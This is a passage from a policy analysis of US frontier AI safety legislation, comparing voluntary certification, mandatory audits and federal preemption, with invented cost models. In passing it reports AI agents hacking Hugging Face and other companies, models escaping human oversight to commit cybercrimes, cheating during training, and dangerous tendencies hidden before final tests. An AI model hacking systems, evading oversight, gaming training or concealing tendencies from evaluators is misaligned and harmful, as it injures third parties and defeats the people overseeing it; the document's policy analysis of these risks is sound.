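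Unlike the certifiers in Ball's scheme, the federal IVOs would not even have a legal reward to withdraw. Trahan's office has indicated that it may strengthen enforcement in a later draft.

### Which state laws the draft would block

The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defines development to include choosing a model's training objectives, training it, and deciding before deployment whether it is safe enough. States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone and laws on how companies offer or use AI after deployment. Injured people could therefore still bring ordinary negligence claims.

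SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law would clearly be at risk. Bullock would accept losing those three in exchange for stronger federal versions, and he thinks most of the AI safety community would too. But he doubts that a court would limit preemption to those three, because judges facing similar clauses have considered a state law's effects as well as its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California restriction on the sale of certain pork because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law barred the state from doing. A rule about what a chatbot may tell a child could likewise in effect regulate how the chatbot is trained.

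On this reading, Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly block these measures as well:

- a Texas law that, among other things, forbids developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material
- California's AB 2013, on the disclosure of training data
- the law that replaced Colorado's contested statute on algorithmic bias
- some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions

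He is unsure whether child safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's, would survive preemption. These laws apply to the companies that operate chatbots, but some of those companies might have to retrain a model to comply. Voluntary certification laws such as Connecticut's would have a better chance, since a developer can ignore them. But a developer that already had to pay a federally licensed IVO twice a year might see little reason to seek a state certificate as well.

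Bullock worries most about laws that states haven't written yet. The existing frontier laws were first steps, and he expects states to want stronger ones between 2027 and 2029 as the risks grow. He therefore calls the draft "net-negative" as written, even though he considers its safety provisions the best introduced in Congress. The clause would expire after three years, so states would recover their powers unless Congress extended it. But that is a long time in AI policy, where less than two years passed between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the Illinois audit law.

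The draft also seems poorly targeted if Ball is right about the patchwork of state laws. It would certainly preempt the frontier safety laws, which he thinks agree with one another, but leave in place many of the pricing and deepfake laws that he thinks conflict. A court that read the clause broadly would preempt more of the pricing and deepfake laws, but probably the child safety laws too.

Bullock argues for repairing the draft instead of abandoning it, mainly because the federal government can't build the necessary expertise in a few months. If AI becomes a serious national security problem within a few years, the government will have to deal with it. Even a weak federal law could give officials the legal powers they would need later. He concedes that much would depend on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has shown little concern about AI safety. States would give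 up laws already in force and rely on an agency that might not use its new powers.

### Proposals from OpenAI, Trahan and Anthropic

The companies that IVOs would inspect have also come to support verification. According to Ball, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published documents favorable to the idea by June 2026. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules that would depend on a model's capabilities. Its list included testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

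Requiring a model to pass an evaluation before it goes on sale is a stronger measure than the audits in the June draft. The request doesn't specify how much state law OpenAI would want to keep. A national rule can bind every developer in the country without displacing state rules, just as the federal minimum wage applies alongside state minimum wages.

OpenAI also backed Trahan's separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to submit their technology to outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Trahan has since revised the bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, the revised version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. It would not set binding federal safety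 standards or override stronger state laws.

Trahan had accepted preemption in June as part of a compromise with Obernolte. The FRONTIER Act shows that Congress could require verification without preemption, but many of the Republicans whose votes a federal law needs want preemption most. The revised bill also has no binding standards, so officials would have to decide largely case by case which models were too dangerous, as they did with Fable, though they would have a law written for the purpose.

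Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text in October. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a license. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic later called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

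A company that had lost its newest model to an export order in June would understandably want a judge to hear the evidence first. But "imminent" is a hard test to meet for a model that nobody outside the company has used yet. If evaluators found that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, they would have good reason to keep it off the market, but they might be unable to show that anyone was about to use it that way. Safety advocates objected that the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress.

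### Objections to the bargain

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, sent the Senate a letter with three minimum conditions for any federal framework: the government, not AI companies, must set binding safety standards; independent audits must be mandatory; and states must be free to go further than federal law. The last condition makes federal law a *floor*, which displaces only weaker protection. The signers cited incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes.

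The Great American AI Act would meet the condition on audits but not the one on state laws. It would only partly meet the condition on binding standards, because the government would set rules for the audits but developers would still write their own safety frameworks. The revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place, but it lacks the binding standards. The Alliance for Secure AI signed the letter and also supported the voluntary certification bills in California and Ohio, so a group can support certification in a state without accepting it in exchange for the loss of other state laws.

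Bullock's conditions are easier for Congress to meet. He would limit preemption to the subjects the federal act covers, so a federal audit rule would displace state audit rules but not state laws on child safety. He also wants a clear penalty for developers that ignore a bad audit, and protection for employees who report serious dangers even when the company has broken no law. The current draft protects only employees who report violations of federal law, and California and other states already protect such reports. Preemption limited in this way would be a fair trade if the federal audits worked. The letter's signers would still object, because states could not strengthen a federal audit rule that proved too weak.

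Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, accuses the AI industry of wanting to escape ordinary law. The accusation fits Ball's original safe harbor fairly well, since it would have excused certified developers from some negligence claims that other companies face. It fits his later draft and the Great American AI Act much less well, because both preserve laws that apply to everyone. But developers might still use a federal standard to defeat some lawsuits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a federal car safety rule blocked a negligence claim over a missing airbag, although the statute expressly preserved common-law liability. The rule had deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices, and the lawsuit would have removed that choice. A frontier developer could try the same argument if federal rules deliberately let it choose among safeguards.

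Free-market critics argue that legislators alarmed by a new technology tend to write rules that protect established companies and discourage experiments, while the general law of negligence and fraud already deals with the harms. Ball's 2025 draft reflects this view in rejecting "prescriptive regulation" of a young technology. The objection is partly right about compulsory audits, which burden newcomers more than companies with large compliance staffs. The Great American AI Act reduces this problem by requiring audits only of large frontier developers and exempting companies with revenue below $50 million from all its frontier rules.

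The same critics have a better argument against powers to block a release. A mistaken audit wastes some of a developer's time and money, but a mistaken block could use up most of the few months in which a new model is profitable. They would also see little point in the FRONTIER Act if, like Londono at the Cato Institute, they think a federal framework is worth having only when it preempts state law. But the general law they rely on is weakest against the most serious harms, as Ball himself concedes about catastrophes.

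### What Illinois would lose and gain

Illinois is a useful test case because it already requires frontier developers to undergo outside audits. Suppose that in 2027 its legislators also want every new frontier model to pass an independent cybersecurity test before release. The four proposals would treat the state quite differently.

| Proposal | Outside verification | Power to stop a model | What Illinois would lose | What Illinois would gain |
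| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball's 2025 draft | Voluntary; developers explain when they use it | No dedicated power | Probably the power to require new disclosures from developers for three years | Federal disclosure rules, including model specifications |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Compulsory every six months, by licensed IVOs | No clear power after a failed audit | Its audit law and the new test, for three years | Licensed auditors and a better-funded federal regulator |
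| FRONTIER Act (as revised by December 2026) | Compulsory outside reviews in the bill OpenAI backed; federal evaluations in the revision | The government could block dangerous models | No stronger state law | A federal regulator that can block a release |
| Anthropic's bill (October 2026) | Evaluators without licenses | The government could block a model after proving imminent catastrophic risk in court | Some state laws, depending on the rewritten text | A federal power to go to court |

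The new cybersecurity test would probably survive under Ball's draft, because it is not a disclosure rule or anything else on his list. The Great American AI Act would block it, because that bill treats deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy as part of development. Illinois could benefit from better federal audits, and its attorney general could seek an injunction against a developer that refused one. But if an IVO found that a model's defenses were poor and the developer released it anyway, the state might have to wait up to three years before it could require the developer to fix them.

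The trade would be worse for New York. The state would lose its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and the federal deadline would usually be 15 days. Its new office would probably also lose much of its power to write rules for frontier developers.

The FRONTIER Act would let Illinois keep both its audit law and the new test, as long as they were stronger than the federal rules. It would also do the least for developers that want to escape differing state laws, because they would have to satisfy a new federal regulator as well as Illinois, California and New York.

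## What happens when developers may decline

The Great American AI Act would force large frontier developers to accept outside inspection. Ball's scheme and the state certification laws leave the choice to the developer. Critics of voluntary oversight think this freedom defeats the purpose, for reasons that run roughly as follows:

1. The developer with the worst safety practices would have to change the most to earn a certificate, so joining would cost it the most.
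2. It would also gain the least, because Ball's safe harbor doesn't cover reckless or grossly negligent conduct.
3. Nothing compels it to join. If it does join, it can leave as soon as the certifier asks for something expensive.
4. Certifiers would therefore spend their time on developers that were fairly careful already, and the scheme would miss the risks that justify it.

The claim about gains is the weakest part. A careless company is more likely to be sued than a careful one, so legal protection could be worth more to the careless company, even with the exception for gross negligence. Whether it would join depends on the amounts involved.

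### The decision as an inequality

A developer that cares only about money joins if

*L* + *R* > *A* + *D*

where *L* is the liability it avoids, *R* is the gain in reputation, *A* is the cost of audits and *D* is the cost of delay, all in dollars per year. To estimate *L*, multiply the chance of losing a misuse lawsuit by what the developer would then have to pay, and count only the claims that the safe harbor would block. *D* is the profit lost while the developer brings its models up to the certifier's standard. It can be large, because a new model earns much of its money in the few months before competitors catch up.

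The figures in this example are invented. Each developer's model could help a criminal cause $5 billion of damage, and a court would award the same amount if it found the developer negligent.

- The **cautious incumbent** is rich and has a 2 percent chance each year of losing such a case. Its safeguards already meet most of the standard.
- The **reckless entrant** has a 10 percent chance of losing. The whole company is worth only $500 million, so it can't lose more than that. In half of these cases the court would find gross negligence, which the safe harbor doesn't forgive. To earn a certificate, it would have to hold back its model for months.
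- The **open-weight developer** is rich and has a 4 percent chance of losing. Once people have downloaded its model, it can't watch what they do with it or take it back.

The open-weight developer appears twice in the table because its decision depends on whether any certifier has written a standard for models like its own.

| Millions of dollars per year | Cautious incumbent | Reckless entrant | Open-weight developer, ordinary standard | Open-weight developer, specialist standard |
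| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability avoided (*L*) | 100 | 25 | 200 | 200 |
| Reputation (*R*) | 40 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Audits (*A*) | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Delay (*D*) | 30 | 150 | 400 | 40 |
| Net gain from joining | +95 | −135 | −205 | +155 |
| Decision | Joins | Declines | Declines | Joins |
| Expected damage from negligence, before joining | 100 | 500 | 200 | 200 |

The entrant declines certification even though it causes five times as much expected harm as the incumbent. A more generous safe harbor wouldn't persuade it to join, since even complete immunity, including for gross negligence, would save it only $50 million a year, against $165 million in costs. Higher damages awards wouldn't work either, because the company has nothing more to lose.

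But the entrant declines largely because it is poor. If it could pay the full $5 billion, the safe harbor would be worth $250 million a year to it, and it would join. So the critics are right about reckless developers with few assets, but much less clearly right about rich ones.

For the open-weight developer, the decision depends on which standard is chosen. Ball points out that developers of open models often can't monitor use, and that anyone who has the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can often remove the safeguards with very little computing power. A standard that required monitoring would in effect forbid the company to release its weights, which explains the $400 million. Ball expects some certifiers to specialize in open models, but also thinks developers of these models face unusually high risk in court, because a claimant can always argue that keeping the weights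 private would have been safer.

The public might get little from a specialist certificate, though. If criminals can remove the safeguards that the certifier checked, people harmed by misuse would have given up their negligence claims for fairly weak protection.

### If the legal reward disappears

When *L* is zero, the incumbent declines because certification brings $40 million in reputational benefit but costs $45 million. A slightly faster certifier could persuade it to accept. The open-weight developer now declines under either standard, and the entrant still declines. California's SB 813 is close to this case, since an audit under it counts only as evidence.

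A weaker reward, such as a rebuttable presumption, might be enough. If it were worth half as much as the safe harbor, the incumbent would still join, and so would the open-weight developer if a specialist certifier existed. This fits Ball's expectation that the scheme would lose some developers under a presumption but survive. With these figures, both rich developers join because of the legal reward, but it doesn't change the poor developer's decision.

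### A model that might change the world

Leicht considers a developer that believes its next model will transform the world. Liability law would hardly restrain such a company, because it would expect the transformed world, rather than today's courts, to judge its actions. The safe harbor would be worth almost nothing to it, while each week of delay might let a rival release such a model first. Under Ball's rules, the company could keep its certificate through years of ordinary products and give it up just before its most important release.

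The developer doesn't have to be right about its model for this to happen. Leicht thinks the sometimes feverish culture at the leading companies could produce the belief on its own. He accepts that these situations are a small share of plausible futures, but suspects that many of the ways AI could go badly wrong are concentrated in them. He also grants that other forms of regulation have trouble with such a developer, though a government could at least step in before the release.

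A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring developers to give the licensing authority several months' notice before they leave and to accept inspection during that time. Officials would at least get a warning, but a departing developer would be under a mandate for those months because it could not refuse inspection.

### A model used only inside the company

Ball's certificate covers models a company uses internally, but his safe harbor doesn't cover harm from that use. Inspecting internal models therefore adds to *A* and *D* but not to *L*.

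A company with popular products might accept inspection of everything else it does in order to get protection for those products. This is an advantage of certifying whole companies instead of single models. A company without products has less reason to accept, because it has no customers who could misuse its models or be impressed by a certificate. Safe Superintelligence is in roughly this position, though it might still want a certificate to reassure investors or officials.

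Even a developer that invites inspectors in can exclude the most sensitive questions from their review. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a newsletter from the MINT Lab, describes a review conducted after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, and METR published their review in August 2026. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behavior arose during training and how to fix it. OpenAI published its own findings on training, including rising rates of complex cheating in a training run that contributed to the model responsible, but the reviewers hadn't examined training.

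Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine training runs as well as finished models, because it expects dangerous tendencies to appear partway through training and become hidden before the final tests. According to MINT Lab, Apollo doubts that it can sell these assessments to developers as help with debugging, because developers already look for faults that hurt their products and their own engineers are better placed to find them. Outsiders are most needed for the problems that developers have the least reason to investigate. If Apollo is right, voluntary inspection can miss serious risks even at a company that has joined the scheme.

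### A foreign developer

A developer whose staff and assets are all abroad has little to fear from an American court, so a safe harbor from American lawsuits offers it little. Leicht notes that the scheme relies on a threat of liability that exists only in the United States.

An example that Ball uses to criticize tort law also illustrates this point. Manus was an AI agent that a Chinese startup marketed mainly to Westerners. It used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If someone had used Manus in a way that injured another person, the easiest company to sue would have been Anthropic, however little it was to blame. The American company would therefore have been the one with a reason to seek a certificate, to avoid that liability.

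A foreign developer might still join to win American customers. If it doesn't, a mandate may not help much, because a state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no presence in the United States.

### What companies did under earlier voluntary schemes

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. Apple signed in 2024. Companies got no legal reward for signing, and nobody was assigned to check what they did. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence in documents the companies published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and settled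 the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, though Apple had had only five months. The worst results were on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also prints 22.9 percent, which can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and none of the rest scored above 67.)

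A company can score zero in this study because it didn't disclose what it did, even if it acted. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether signing changed anyone's behavior. The results are still suggestive. Every company reported what its models could do, which helps to sell them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Some of those ten do little model development of their own, so some commitments were a poor fit for them.

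Signing required almost nothing of companies, which is probably why so many did it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more of developers and gives them more in return. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. A developer that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. This means less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

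Kroet (2025) reported in August that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. According to TechInformed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the rest "overreach". No Chinese developer was on either list.

Meta refused outright to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta may also have found some of the code's demands unusually hard to meet because it had released the weights of its Llama models, though Kaplan didn't give that as a reason in his statement.

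The code shows that a legal reward can attract most of the leading Western developers. It is weaker evidence for Ball's scheme, though, because the AI Act binds Meta and the Chinese companies whether they sign or not, and a company that declines must prove its compliance another way. Under Ball's scheme, a developer that declined certification would have nothing to prove until somebody sued it.

### Responsible Care

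The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. Its American trade association created the Responsible Care program in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices and assessed their own progress each year, but the program didn't specify how much pollution they had to cut. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the program's first decade, the association expelled no members for falling short.

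In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the emissions expected from a plant of the same size in the same part of the industry. They then checked which firms joined and how quickly members and non-members improved.

Larger and better-known firms joined more often. So did dirtier firms, which is the opposite of what critics of voluntary AI certification predict. Dirtier firms probably joined because members could gain respectability without doing much. In the inequality's terms, *A* and *D* were close to zero, and a company with a bad record had the most to gain in *R*.

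King and Lenox found that members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler of their two statistical models, members improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant after accounting for fixed differences between firms, and they warn against concluding that the program did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and the improvement after 1990 came mainly from faster progress among non-members. One explanation they suggest is that the program drew public attention to the firms outside it. If so, a voluntary scheme might put useful pressure on companies that decline to join.

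Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, later addressed a gap in this analysis: firms that join a program may differ from others in ways the data don't show, and those differences could hide a real effect. So they looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, local pressure over a factory in New Jersey might push a company into the program without directly changing what its plant in Louisiana emits. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found no reduction in pollution from membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to similar non-members, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress.

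The industry replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with outside verification. Both studies cover the years before that change, so they are evidence against voluntary schemes without inspectors. Ball's scheme, by contrast, has inspectors who visit every year and can withdraw the certificate.

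King and Lenox point to the nuclear power industry as a more hopeful case. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a member, and in one instance the regulator ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of the institute, credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents and calls the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A power company that left the institute would still face the regulator, whereas an AI developer that left Ball's scheme would face only the courts and whatever mandates its state had passed.

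Careless developers will join a voluntary scheme for the badge if its certifiers are lax, as polluting chemical firms did. If the certifiers are strict, those developers will stay out unless they lose something by doing so.

### Is current law the right comparison?

Supporters reply that critics should compare certification with existing law rather than with a perfect mandate. Without the scheme, nobody would inspect a reckless new developer either. If that developer declines to join, the public is no worse off than before, and the developers that do join become safer.

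This is a fair point about the entrant, but it overlooks what the public loses when the others join. The cautious incumbent causes $100 million of expected harm a year and pays the same amount in expected damages. According to Ball, only about half of the money paid out in tort cases reaches the victims, and the rest goes mostly to lawyers and administration. So victims suffer $100 million of harm and get $50 million back. Under the safe harbor they would get nothing back and would be better off only if certification cut the harm by more than half. That would be hard to achieve because the company already met most of the standard. Certification could also prevent harm for which victims would never have won compensation, which would make the trade better for the public.

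When Ball wrote in April 2025, no state had a safety law for frontier developers, but by the summer of 2026 three did. Opt-in certification now has to improve on those laws as well as on the courts.

Supporters add that a developer that declines remains fully liable, and its refusal might look bad to a jury. The Business Software Alliance's complaint about California's "voluntary" audits suggests that a rich company would take this risk seriously. The risk wouldn't worry the entrant, the foreign developer or Leicht's believer in a transformed world, because none of them expects to pay damages.

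### Insurers, customers and public buyers

A better reply is that other companies could make a certificate hard to refuse. Ball expects frontier developers to depend heavily on their reputations when they sell large-scale automation to businesses, especially in regulated industries. He thinks a certificate with some government authority behind it may matter far more to them than a standard fine.

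In the invented example, the entrant would join if the certificate's benefit to its reputation were worth more than $140 million a year instead of $5 million. That could happen if banks, hospitals and government agencies refused to buy uncertified models. A state could start by changing its own purchasing rules, which would impose nothing on developers that didn't want to sell to it.

Insurers could exert similar pressure. Ball recounts that in the 1980s, uncertainty about tort liability left vaccine makers, airplane makers and even day care providers unable to afford insurance, and sometimes unable to get it at all. An insurer that doubted it could judge an AI company might insist on a certificate. But a developer can go without insurance unless its customers, investors or the law require it.

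These pressures would probably work best on companies that sell to cautious institutions. They would have less effect on a maker of consumer chatbots, and almost none on a laboratory that sells nothing. Buyers can also reward the wrong thing. King and Lenox mention that some socially responsible investment funds favored firms that adopted trade associations' standards, but membership in Responsible Care was a poor guide to how clean a company was.

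If developers came under enough pressure to join, the scheme would be voluntary only in name. The US government accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign its code, which is officially optional.

### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The House had passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. Apart from the audit requirement, the law resembles those in California and New York. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois.

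The audit rule applies to "large frontier developers", which Illinois defines by the same computing and revenue thresholds as California. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out how the audits will work:

- **Timing:** Each developer must have an audit every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, if that is later.
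- **The auditor:** It must have experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.
- **Access:** The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents that the act makes the developer publish. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid it to copy material or take notes.
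- **The report:** The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain any material departures, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Wang and colleagues found that the White House commitments lacked this kind of public verification. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on audits of frontier developers, endorsed the bill.

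The audit checks compliance, and much of what the developer must comply with is its own safety framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the purpose is to confirm that companies follow "their own standards". If a developer's framework promised a test of hacking ability before every release and the company skipped one, the auditor would have to report the lapse. If the framework promised only a brief internal discussion of hacking risks, and the discussion took place, the auditor might find nothing wrong. A certifier in Ball's scheme would instead apply its own standard and could refuse the certificate. The IVOs in the Great American AI Act would also judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

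### Whether the Illinois law answers the objection

SB 315 doesn't let the large developers it covers decline the audit or drop it before an important release, and nobody loses a legal claim in exchange.

The reckless entrant would probably escape the audit in Illinois, because a company worth $500 million is unlikely to have annual revenue above the $500 million threshold. It would still have to publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours, like any other developer that trains a model above the computing threshold. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales would escape the audit too. The revenue threshold spares small companies a heavy cost, but it also exempts some of the developers that critics worry about most. A threshold based on spending, like the $1 billion in Ball's 2025 draft, would cover the rich laboratory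 but not the reckless entrant.

Leicht's developer would have to accept the audit if its revenue were high enough. But the audit happens only once a year and can't block a release. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which wouldn't deter a company that expected to change the world. Even in the ordinary example, where an audit costs $15 million, a company that cared only about money might prefer to pay the fine. Still, few large companies would openly break a safety law to save so little, especially if they had business customers to keep.

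The law does more for models used inside a company, because it requires large developers to send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every quarter. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) lists this among the law's main duties. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor examines compliance with the whole act, which would include these summaries. If the audit covers only the safety framework, as the NYU center's description suggests, perhaps nobody outside the company would check whether the summaries were accurate.

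Foreign developers must comply if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in Illinois. A large Chinese company that sold access to its model in Chicago would have to comply. One that only published its model's weights online might argue that it did none of these things in Illinois. Even if that argument failed, the attorney general, who alone can enforce the act, would have trouble collecting a fine from the company.

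Compulsory audits could also make voluntary certification more attractive. The cautious incumbent will have to pay the $15 million for an audit whether or not it seeks certification. If a certifier could reuse that work, a certificate would cost the company only the $30 million of delay, less than the $40 million it gains in reputation. The company would then join even if certification offered no protection from lawsuits.

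## Who chooses the standard and the certifier

A mandatory audit may still be easy to pass. In Illinois, a large developer writes the safety framework that the auditor checks, chooses the auditor and may pay its fee. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that frontier companies should not also decide what counts as passing. They note that Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies, and that Anthropic found out only months later, when it reviewed its records.

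Their essay compares AI with drugs and company accounts, where outsiders make the final judgment. These two industries work quite differently, however. The Food and Drug Administration decides for itself whether a drug is safe enough to sell. A listed American company hires and pays its own auditor, who applies accounting rules that the company didn't write. An inspection can therefore be independent in some respects and not in others, depending on who makes four decisions:

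- how much risk is acceptable, such as how sure anyone must be that a model won't help a beginner make a biological weapon
- which tests and safeguards show that a developer meets that level (the technical standard)
- which certifier inspects the developer
- who pays the certifier

| Scheme | Acceptable risk | Technical standard | Choice of certifier | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball's proposal | The certifier | The certifier | The developer | Not specified; probably the developer |
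| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | The government | The private regulator | The developer | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly the developer | Mostly the developer | The developer | The developer |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | The certifier, which judges whether safeguards are adequate | Mostly the developer, with federal rules on what an audit must contain | The developer | The developer |

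Ball doesn't say who would pay the certifiers. He lists cost among the things they would compete on, which makes most sense if developers pay the fees. He also expected the certifiers to be nonprofits, which would still need income.

In his scheme, each certifier formally decides how much risk to accept when it writes its standard, but developers pick their certifier and so in effect choose their own level of risk. The licensing commission has no safety target of its own, so it would have little reason to turn away a competent certifier with a weak standard.

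### Certifiers that compete by asking less

A certifier earns fees from a developer only if the developer chooses it. If two certifiers offer the same legal protection, the less demanding one should win clients, and its rival will have to relax its standard or close.

A lax certifier could be worse than an ordinary weak regulator, because its certificate also blocks lawsuits. The developer would still have to obey laws such as SB 53, but it would in effect be unregulated for any carelessness the safe harbor covers.

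Ball argues that revocation counters this "race to the bottom" because it hurts every client of a lax certifier. The shared penalty should keep careful developers away from a certifier with a bad reputation, even if using it would save them money.

Whether it does depends on the size of the saving and the chance of revocation. Suppose the cautious incumbent from the earlier example and an equally rich but careless developer can choose between two certifiers, Strict and Lax, which each charge $15 million a year. As before, the figures are invented. Protection is worth $100 million a year to the cautious developer and $250 million to the careless one. Strict makes its clients fix their safeguards before they release a model, and the delay costs the cautious developer $30 million a year and the careless one $150 million. Lax requires no fixes. If Lax loses its license, its clients go without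 protection for a year.

A developer gains from choosing Lax if the delay it avoids costs more than the protection it can expect to lose.

| Annual chance that Lax loses its license | Cautious developer's gain from choosing Lax ($ million) | Careless developer's gain from choosing Lax ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | +25 | +137.5 |
| 20% | +10 | +100 |
| 40% | −10 | +50 |
| 70% | −40 | −25 |

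The cautious developer prefers Strict once the chance of revocation passes 30 percent, and the careless one does once it passes 60 percent. At 40 percent, Ball's threat of revocation moves the cautious developer to Strict, as he intends, but the careless one stays with Lax and keeps its legal protection until the commission acts. This split would still be useful, because a certifier whose only client is known to be careless is easy to spot.

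### Would the commission revoke the license?

The chance of revocation, which the example has so far held fixed, probably depends on who would lose protection. Suppose the commission has a 50 percent chance each year of catching Lax. Once it does, it always revokes Lax's license if Lax covers only the careless developer, but only one time in five if Lax covers both developers, because revocation would then strip protection from the whole industry at once. Covering both developers therefore lowers the annual chance of revocation from 50 percent to 10 percent.

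The cautious developer can work out that joining Lax saves it $30 million and risks an expected loss of only $10 million, because the commission hesitates to act once the cautious developer is a client. Its arrival also cuts the careless developer's expected loss from $125 million to $25 million. Both developers end up with Lax, and Strict has no clients. If Strict then closes, the commission has even less reason to act, since the developers would have no other certifier.

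With a dozen developers, no single one would change the odds this much, and the outcome would depend on which certifier most of them started with. If most began with Strict, a lax certifier would be small enough to punish, and careful developers would avoid it. If most began with Lax, they would be fairly safe with it. The commission's first few licensing decisions would therefore matter a great deal.

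It is unclear whether a harsher penalty would help. Ball leaves open whether revocation would also expose developers to claims over past harm. If it did, and raised the cautious developer's potential loss from $100 million to $400 million, a 10 percent chance of revocation would be enough to make it choose Strict. But a commission reluctant to remove a year's protection might be more reluctant to impose a penalty four times as large. If the chance of revocation fell to 5 percent, the expected loss would be $20 million, and Lax would again be cheaper.

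Ball's side can reasonably respond that revocation would return the companies to ordinary negligence law, which applies to them now, without closing any developer or taking any model off the market. The commission might therefore be less afraid to revoke than a bank regulator is to close a large bank.

Credit-rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that assembled mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could switch to a rival that promised a better rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad statistical models and a national housing crash also contributed to these downgrades.

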